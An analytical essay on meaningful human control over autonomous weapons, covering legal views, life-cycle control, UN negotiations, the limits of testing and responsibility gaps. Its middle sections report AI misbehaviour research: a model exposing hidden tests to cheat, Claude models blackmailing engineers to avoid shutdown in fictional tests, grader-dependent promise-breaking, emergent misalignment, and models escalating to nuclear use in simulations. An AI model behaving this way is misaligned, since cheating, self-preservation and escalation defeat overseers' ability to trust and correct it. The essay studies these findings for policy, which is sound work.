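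A harder objection to answer is that tired and frightened people kill civilians by mistake, and a machine might do so less often. The ICRC replies that promoters often claim new weapons will be more precise, yet today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation." This is a good reason to doubt such claims, but wars differ in their aims and rules of engagement, so it does not show whether machines or people make more mistakes. The legal argument is stronger here because it does not depend on machines being worse. Its supporters should then accept that relying on human judgment might sometimes lead to deaths that a machine would have avoided.

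### Replacing control with command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think speed and jamming are good reasons to abandon meaningful human control, which they describe as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They say such control wastes the advantages of autonomy. They would instead give machines orders as in mission command, where a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out.

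Their example is a fictional uncrewed vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it relaxes the limit and takes the detour. The commander approves the detour after it has begun. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well.

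For an ambulance, it probably is. The explicit thresholds and reporting orders are also useful, because they give a commander something more exact than "use your judgment." But mission command depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues concede does not carry over to machines. A commander can have confidence in a machine based on its tests and record, but the machine shares none of the commander's experience or beliefs.

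Their account of control is also narrower than the one its advocates defend, since Article 36 and the ICRC both allow a weapon to act alone within strict limits. The disagreement is over what should happen when the weapon reaches one of those limits and nobody answers. The vehicle modified itself, in the sense used here, when it relaxed its own limit without approval. If it were the drone, and the limit were the edge of its rectangle, Directive 3000.09 would require it to break off the attack, and Stop Killer Robots would ban any weapon that could continue.

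## The view that control must run through a system's whole life

A third group of writers concludes that neither designers, who know the drone's software, nor commanders, who know the road, can supply enough control alone. They count everything people do with a system as part of human control, from the first specification to the report after an attack and the decision about whether to fly again. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes an imagined case in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks only whether its operator had control. The article extends that question to the developers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas.

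### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give this view a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions, which requires that a person's way of deciding respond to reasons and that the person have accepted it as their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that they ought to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go out, so their way of deciding does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the means by which people decide and act, and turn both requirements into conditions for meaningful human control.

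The tracking condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A system can therefore fail the condition even if it has made no mistakes so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drone that learned to recognise mud instead of tanks has the same fault, even if every muddy vehicle so far has been a tank.

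Accurate recognition does not guarantee tracking either. The drone that attacks the returned white lorries identifies them correctly, but it cannot detect that the reason for attacking them no longer applies.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be in no state to make decisions when they crash, but whose responsibility traces back to the choice to drink.

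A system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Suppose a drone recognises tanks by their shape in any weather and holds its fire when it sees anything else on the road, as its commander wants. The engineers who understand the drone consider its use the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but wrongly believes the drone can also tell a troop lorry from a civilian one. On tank missions the drone meets the tracking condition, but it fails tracing because no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for what it does. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but nobody is well placed to stop the commander from sending it after lorries.

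An engineer might find the fault in the drone that learned to recognise mud and explain it to the commander. If she launches the drone against tanks anyway, knowing that it may hit a muddy lorry and that she will have to answer for it, the drone passes tracing but fails tracking. It responds to mud, whereas her reason for attacking is that the vehicle is a tank.

If the commander had wanted to destroy civilian lorries too, the weapon might have tracked the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may still track the reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. They would call this a deliberate crime committed with a weapon under human control. That seems right, since murderers usually control their weapons, but it means that an attack can meet both conditions and still be unlawful.

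Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also address the dispute over whether people should control weapons in advance or when force is used. They cite Peter Asaro, who wants a person to make a "near-time decision" before each attack, and Roorda, who thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. The two philosophers agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon from a distance and without making the last decision, but they doubt that commanders can do what the procedures assume. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous drone, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could take over its software, and how well trained the people monitoring it are. An order to consider all this does not give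 the general the knowledge to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore ask for better training, and argue that designers have a duty to build systems that users can realistically check.

### Control is already spread out

In a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, Ekelhof followed a routine bombing mission to question whether people control today's weapons because a pilot or gunner operates them directly, as debates about autonomous weapons often assume. The post draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and on observation of military exercises.

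An air force sends an F-16 to bomb a military compound at night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot receives its description and coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, recommended weapons and an aim point. The pilot then flies to where a satellite-guided bomb can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse the law.

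This pilot resembles the person pressing a "fire" button who, according to the group Article 36, does not have control. Ekelhof concludes that it makes more sense to ask whether the whole organisation controls its decisions about targets than whether the pilot does. Armed forces distribute control among those who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm, choose weapons and impose restrictions, and some of them finish their work before anyone has considered which weapon to use. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly treats human control as the whole set of structures that people create to manage war. It considers an autonomous weapon impermissible if the weapon does not comply with the rules of those structures.

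Ekelhof's example is a good argument against any rule based only on the last person in the chain. It is a weaker argument for autonomous weapons, because in the F-16 mission several people considered one particular compound. The people who send the drone down the road consider a class of vehicles and an area, but not the particular lorry it hits, and dividing the work among more planners would not change that.

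### Reassessing a system after people start using it

Planners can also make a reasonable decision and later find that they were mistaken about the system. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, is about armed forces that act in good faith and have carried out all the tests and reviews the law requires. They will still miss some faults, because a battlefield can present an almost unlimited range of inputs and trained models often fail on combinations that look harmless to a person. Enemies also look for these faults and need to find only one.

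Kwik illustrates this with two invented cases. In one, drones on a month-long operation kill several civilians because a pattern in the region's traditional clothing, seen from a particular angle, makes the software misclassify them. The testers had included typical local clothing but missed that combination. In the other, officers under pressure write urgent messages to a language model that advises on targets, and in response the model prioritizes speed over accuracy. After a month, a campaign group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian.

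People's knowledge of the two systems changed during that month, but the systems themselves did not. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation". A rule that requires a new review only when somebody modifies a weapon would therefore miss both cases.

Kwik wants people to reassess such systems at two levels. The legal reviewers who approved a system would treat their approval as provisional, collect data from its use without waiting for complaints, and restrict or withdraw approval when the data justified it. They might forbid the drone in regions where people commonly wear such patterns, and revoke approval for the targeting adviser. This review would probably take longer than a month, so the units using the system would also have to act. Platoon commanders would check the results of their attacks, including harm to civilians, and share them with other platoons and their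 superiors. They would adjust their plans before the next attack.

A commander could reasonably stop using the drone, or launch it only after surveillance had found no local civilians in the area. But it would be unreasonable to check only for distinctive clothing, because the reports at that stage would show that the victims were local people but not why the software had failed.

A rough calculation shows why the platoons need to share reports. Suppose the drone normally hits a civilian in one attack out of 200, the clothing fault raises this to one in 50, and each of ten platoons makes 20 attacks in a month. Even without the fault, a platoon would have about a 10% chance of hitting a civilian at least once that month, so a commander who sees one such strike could easily blame bad luck. Across all ten platoons, the fault would cause the total to average four, while drones without it would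 have only about a 2% chance of reaching four or more. Four strikes in the combined reports would therefore suggest a fault.

With this method, the first victims may die before anyone learns of the fault, and the method can still fail if nobody finds out who the victims were. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan, who found that US assessments after attacks often rest on incomplete data and rarely cover harm to civilians. In Ekelhof's example too, poor visibility may leave the air force knowing little more than whether the bomb hit. Kwik suggests that systems record all their inputs and outputs, as an airliner's flight recorder does. This would help engineers find a cause, but the log would list a misclassified civilian as a valid target, so somebody would still have to check it against other evidence.

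Kwik offers the framework as best practice, not as a binding rule, and acknowledges that it diverts military resources. For example, surveillance aircraft that look for civilian casualties after an attack are not available to look for the enemy.

### The United Nations draft

The December 2025 draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) includes a version of the life-cycle view. Under clause III.8, states must take the draft's bans and other rules into account when they design and develop LAWS, as well as when they use them. Under clause IV.3, states should ensure "there is context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle of LAWS."

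These clauses extend the talks well beyond the moment of attack, but they contain few requirements that anyone could check. III.8 uses "must", but a ministry could comply by taking a requirement into account and then deciding against it. IV.3 covers control itself, but only as something states "should" ensure. Neither clause specifies who should exercise control at each stage, or what control over a contractor's labelling instructions would involve. V.5 is firmer and requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. Kwik's cases might not trigger those mechanisms, because each strike could look like a lawful accident.

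Critics raised some of these problems in January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations, and that one delegation asked for oversight of development and supply chains. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected that the draft no longer required the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Stop Killer Robots suggested adding these qualities to the life-cycle part if they were not restored to their old place. The omission matters for the tracing condition because nobody can properly understand a system whose effects they cannot explain.

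The group later revised and renumbered the text. In a September transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair says he removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria regretted the removal because the paragraph had covered manufacturing. The key phrase had also become "control and human judgment". In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read this as requiring constant direct control "at every phase of its use". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations. In November, states agreed to further talks but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*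 (2026).

### When many people share control

The main objection to the life-cycle view is that sharing control among many people may leave none of them in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one way this could happen. Programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, while commanders take on those decisions but overestimate what the weapon can do. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm.

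One reply is that armed forces can name an owner for each stage and make that person keep records. To test this, suppose the person in charge of the drone's labelling records that police carriers count as armoured vehicles, because the enemy's police are fighting at the front. An engineer sets the threshold after trials in open country. Testers use similar terrain, and an official approves the drone for rural areas. A year later, the front reaches villages where police are using the same carriers to evacuate residents. The commander sees that the drone is approved for rural areas and launches it, and it destroys a carrier full of residents.

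Every stage had a named owner and a complete record, and each decision looks defensible by itself. The records would let investigators find the outdated assumption quickly, and the armed forces could correct it before the next flight. Kwik's method depends on this. But the records did not prevent the strike, because nobody had the job of comparing the labelling decision with the situation in the villages.

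The reply therefore works only if somebody is also responsible for how the stages fit together. This person would need to understand the records, know where the drone was going and have the authority to ground it. The tracing condition supports this, because it requires one person to have both understanding and responsibility. Armed forces can divide the work of building and using a weapon as much as they like, provided that somebody still understands the result. A successor would also have to take over whenever this person moved on, since a drone may outlast several postings.

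Saxon's list suggests that this job would be very demanding, and perhaps impossible for some systems. Where it was impossible, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to conclude that the system is outside meaningful human control, no matter how many people had signed for their part of it. The person would also depend on records that may not exist, given the gaps Lugo and Davis found in the Pentagon's rules on training data.

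## Whether training and testing deliver the behaviour designers intend

Anyone who relies on control in advance must assume that a trained system will behave as its designers intended, or that tests will show when it does not. The other two views depend less on this assumption, so the dispute between the three begins with how far to trust training and testing.

### Three ways behaviour departs from intention

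Training reduces a measure of error that may poorly reflect what the designers want. Suppose a drone's model is trained to recognise tanks using 10,000 pictures, 50 of which show armoured ambulances labelled "not a tank". A model that mistakes all 50 for tanks can still classify 99.5% of the pictures correctly. Training may do little to correct those mistakes unless somebody gives them extra weight.

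Language models that write software provide a documented example. Developers often reward them for passing automated tests, which stand in for software that works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model included code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

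Training data can also leave out conditions that the system will meet. A classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, which works only while the link between hospital and disease stays as it was in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all the data meant to make Anthropic's Claude 4 models harmless consisted of conversations. In fictional tests where the models could act by using software tools, some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute this mainly to the gap in the training data. A military drone trained only on summer images would have the same kind of gap if it were deployed in winter.

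Third, an adversary may work out what a system has learned and exploit it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of those games against other models. An enemy who discovers that the drone looks for turrets could likewise hide its real turrets and build wooden decoys.

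These cases come from civilian AI and a simulation, not from fielded weapons. They show that each kind of failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in armies, which have little reason to publish their own examples.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A system can also pass a test for a reason that no longer applies once the test is over. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether a model was trying to do its task or to get the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour in training, so researchers cannot tell them apart by observation alone.

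The team therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

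A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers found a similar but uneven increase when the disputed preference was a trivial matter of programming style. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that developers had trained to cheat on tests, behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

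Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. OpenAI had given these versions of o3 no safety training, so the figures were not measured on a finished product. They are even less informative about the drone's tank recogniser, which has no representation of a grader and so cannot tailor its output to one.

The result matters more for decision-support systems built on language models. Suppose a targeting adviser correctly answers all hundred legal problems in an army's test. If it responds to signs that somebody is grading it for caution, its answers may change in a headquarters where the only visible measure of success is the number of targets per day. To find out, testers would have to vary the legal problems and also, as this experiment did, what the adviser has learned about its evaluators.

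### Which training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of repairing the gap in Claude's training. They measured misbehaviour with three fictional dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and compared the results. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
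|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, with the model declining to misbehave | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The 15% rate is surprising because the team had trained the model on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in situations very similar to the test, yet most of the misbehaviour remained. Training it on examples of advice to users worked far better, although in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to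 19%.

Another drawback of training on dilemmas like those in the test, and probably the more important one for armies, is that it improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Engineers who keep adjusting the drone until it passes on one test range run a similar risk, because the pass may show mainly that they have fitted the drone to that range.

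Anthropic ran these tests on its own models in invented situations. The findings apply most directly to language models that advise staff or control other software, because an image classifier cannot learn from an explanation of the reasons for its behaviour. Even for language models, a low rate in three dilemmas does not show what the rate would be in a war.

Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before giving them the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical training at the second stage could still end up with different values because the documents used at the first stage differed. An army that buys a model and adds its own training therefore cannot predict the result from its own data alone.

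Training for a narrow purpose can also affect behaviour outside that purpose. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". A follow-up, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), describes the effect as broad but uneven, so a tester who asks only a few questions might miss it. The researchers tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. However, activity inside the models before the narrow training helped predict which answers would go wrong afterwards, which might eventually help testers decide where to look.

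This does not show that training a model to recognise tanks will make it hostile, because pictures of vehicles, unlike insecure code, are not harmful material. The more plausible military risk is that a language model trained to write messages to deceive an enemy might become less honest with its own side. Checking only the quality of the messages would not reveal this.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

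Payne's experiment put models in situations closer to military decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made an already extreme choice worse.

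The most useful result for testers is how GPT-5.2's behaviour changed when games had a deadline. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% of the time to every time, and its record against the other models improved from no wins in four games to six in eight. A ministry that tested it only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios.

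The numbers support few conclusions beyond these. Each model played a leader only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which makes it hard to tell a model's own tendencies from its portrayal of the role. The study had no human players for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three that it tested.

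The experiment shows that restraint in one set of tests may be poor evidence of restraint in another. It does not show what these models would advise a real government, and no army in it had given them control of anything.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose testers show the drone *n* civilian lorries, one at a time, and it never mistakes one for a tank. If its true rate of error were *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* once this chance falls to 5%, so they need

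*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 2,995 trials without a mistake, and for 1 in 10,000, to 29,956. If testers allow for a single mistake, they need about 4,740 trials to establish the 1 in 1,000 rate. After engineers retrain the drone, the count strictly speaking starts again from zero.

The formula requires a value for *p*, which Directive 3000.09 does not give. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 can be too high, since the drone that hit two lorries for every tank after the front moved had that rate.

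Time is another difficulty. If each live trial takes ten minutes, 29,956 trials take about 208 days without a break. A simulator can run that many much faster, but the results show only how the drone behaves in the simulator.

The trials also have to be independent. Video frames from the same flight are not independent, because the light, the road and many of the vehicles are the same throughout. If the drone always behaves consistently within a flight, 3,000 frames from 30 flights count as 30 trials, and the testers can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one flight in ten.

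The most serious problem arises when the trials do not resemble the battlefield. Suppose the drone misidentifies one lorry in 10,000 on dry ground and one in 20 in snow, and the testers work only on dry ground. It has about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. If a tenth of the lorries it meets in service are in snow, it will misidentify about one in 200 overall, five times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. Their calculation was correct only for dry ground. If they had run 300 of the trials in snow, they would almost certainly have found the fault.

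Testers can include snow because they know it matters. They are less likely to think of the clothing pattern in Kwik's example, and running more of the usual trials will not help much.

An enemy makes matters worse by choosing the conditions deliberately. A certain pattern of paint might make the drone mistake a tank for a lorry, but appear by chance on only one tank in a million. A random sample of 2,995 tanks would have about a 0.3% chance of including one with the pattern. But an enemy that discovers the pattern can paint it on every tank. The failure rate then depends on how many tanks the enemy can paint, which the formula doesn't account for. Hiring people to attack the system as an enemy would is valuable, but no number of failed attempts can rule out a weakness.

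In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs doubted that anyone had a proven method for testing adaptive, less predictable systems, because the same test may give different results when repeated. This applies more to language models and to systems that learn in the field than to a frozen image recogniser. A frozen recogniser normally gives the same answer to the same picture, although a drone never sees exactly the same picture twice.

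### The state of Pentagon testing

Department of Defense testers acknowledge many of these limits. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools for doing so are still emerging.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director writes that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and that simulations must fill part of the gap. Engineers must keep checking those simulations against physical tests. The report's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon is developing validated, high-fidelity models. It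 also calls for more staff with the software and data analysis skills to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems.

Instead, the office shrank after the defense secretary ordered it in May 2025 to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that some processes became simpler but the office lost capacity to oversee tests. Some of the remaining staff took on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They told the auditors that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

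The tables that GAO published put DOT&E's authorised civilian posts at 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The unit for land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 posts to five. Over roughly the same period the number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. That works out at about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards, even though the list was a third shorter. (The count of posts includes administrators and leaves out military staff, so the real workload is uncertain.)

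Faster buying adds to the strain on testing. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets programmes skip some of the usual steps, and DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use it to avoid certain tests. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year specifically to expand its oversight of such programmes.

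GAO had already found fault with the Pentagon's testing policies in December 2025, when it made 13 recommendations for changing them. These included that programmes test in repeated rounds, keep asking users for their views and involve testers when planning how to buy a weapon. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

A third audit, from October 2026, dealt with AI directly. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon had filled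 only three of the ten posts it authorised in 2023 for the group that helps teach those principles.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The six teams that identified risks may have been the more careful ones, since teams have to look for risks to find them. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because only continued monitoring would reveal Kwik's clothing fault or the drift in performance that follows a move to a new front.

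These audits are evidence about the people who would have to catch a faulty AI weapon before it reached troops. None of them identifies an AI weapon that reached troops untested and then failed. The view that design, testing and command are enough depends on those people more than either competing view does, so it is odd that the government that holds this view most firmly has halved their number.

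### Narrow systems in bounded settings

Defenders of control in advance can reasonably reply that most of the alarming experiments concern language models, which can face almost any situation. A weapon can be limited to one task, a few kinds of target and a small area. A gun that protects a ship from missiles searches for fast objects heading towards the ship, usually against a background of sea or sky, so its testers can list and try most of the conditions that matter.

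Narrowing the drone's task also greatly reduces the testing it needs. Suppose it has to work in five kinds of terrain, four seasons and three kinds of light, and among ten types of vehicle. At 2,995 trials for each of the 600 combinations, testing would take about 1.8 million trials. If the army approves the drone for only one kind of terrain, one season and daylight, ten combinations remain and the total drops below 30,000. Testers can reduce the number further with design of experiments, a method DOT&E recommends, in which they spread trials across conditions and use statistics to estimate the effect of each. The reduction depends on those effects combining in fairly regular ways, which is not guaranteed with a trained model.

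Kutasov and colleagues also partly support defenders. They think training a model directly on a problem makes sense when the problem is narrow, such as one known method of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. Their warning applies to failures broader than any test.

Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that military buyers also have stronger safeguards than commercial ones. They must put weapons through legal review and take the risk of failure seriously, while a software company can gain by releasing an imperfect product quickly. The contrast was reasonable at the time, but it depends on what military leaders reward. In January 2026, in remarks quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

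Even the ship's gun is harder to test than the argument suggests. DOT&E reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies for use in their operational tests. The Navy's supersonic practice target cannot fly all the evasive manoeuvres of real anti-ship missiles, and the uncrewed ship it uses to test close-in defences is nearing the end of its life. These problems affect ordinary weapons as much as AI. Money and time could solve many of them, so they are a reason to build better targets rather than evidence that testing is impossible. But until the Navy has those targets, a clean test record shows only how the gun performs against targets that are easier to hit than enemy missiles.

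The reply also depends on the boundary holding in use. The drone's software can keep it inside a rectangle, and a commander can refuse to launch it in snow, but neither can stop the enemy from bringing decoys into the approved area. A careful army can probably gather enough evidence to justify relying on the design of weapons that attack hard-to-imitate objects in places with few civilians. These are roughly the weapons the ICRC would permit, although it would still want a person to judge each attack.

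The uses of a language model that advises a headquarters are much harder to limit, because officers can ask it anything, in any words and under any deadline. Designers could restrict it to a short list of thoroughly tested questions, but it would then lose much of the flexibility that made the army want it.

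## Who is responsible when a designed system does unlawful harm

Since no test can catch every fault, some approved weapons will eventually kill people they should not have killed. Several philosophers have argued that some of these deaths would fall into a responsibility gap, because it would be unfair to blame anyone for them. Lawyers face a related problem, because most ways of holding an individual legally responsible depend on what that person intended or knew.

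### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was writing about civilian machines that learn, such as lifts and robot pets. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying how it behaves. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the operator is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
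3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules after it leaves the maker, so nobody can specify its behaviour fully. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
4. Neither the maker nor the operator therefore has enough control over some of what the machine does, and blaming either of them for it would be unjust.

In one example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it.

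Step 3 fits a drone that learns in the field much better than one with a frozen model. Matthias would reply that even a frozen neural network is a black box, which engineers can examine only by giving it test patterns. But engineers can estimate from those tests how often it fails. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge as useless for settling responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors.

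The argument that nobody is responsible for the harm seems weakest where it claims that officials could not have known about it in advance. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank, and an army expects it to pass 3,000 lorries during a campaign. Nobody can predict which lorry it will hit, but there is a 95% chance that it will hit at least one. Officials who know this and approve the drone have chosen to impose that risk on the people in the lorries. They may have good reasons, but they can't say they didn't know it could happen.

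In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers a harder version of the problem, set in war. An imagined aircraft run by advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try and finds a difficulty with every candidate.

The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

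Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing weapons. But he argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and that beyond some degree of autonomy it becomes unfair to punish the commander.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer, and suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person. Losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

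Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, so deploying such a weapon would be unethical. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too young to take the blame.

Sparrow's argument depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon whose actions are merely hard to predict, because such a weapon is close enough to artillery. The drone on the road is hard to predict, but it has no reasons of its own for attacking a lorry, so the argument does not yet apply to it. The argument would apply to a machine that chose its own ends, but Sparrow does not claim that any existing weapon does this.

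### Whether the replies close the gap

One reply is that some deaths are simply accidents. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) describes a version by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare weapons with bridges. Engineers must build a bridge to an agreed standard, and drivers must obey its weight limit. If the bridge collapses because one of them failed to do so, that person is responsible, but perhaps nobody is responsible if it collapses in a once-in-a-century storm that the standard deliberately left out.

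The comparison with a bridge helps only if someone has set a standard for acceptable failure. Directive 3000.09 allows for some unintended attacks but does not specify how many, so when the drone hits a lorry, nobody can tell whether it fell short of the standard or had an accident that the standard allows. Unlike drivers, who benefit from a cheaper bridge, the families in the lorries gain nothing from a cheaper drone and had no say in its error rate. Whoever sets that rate should have to justify it to others besides the buyer.

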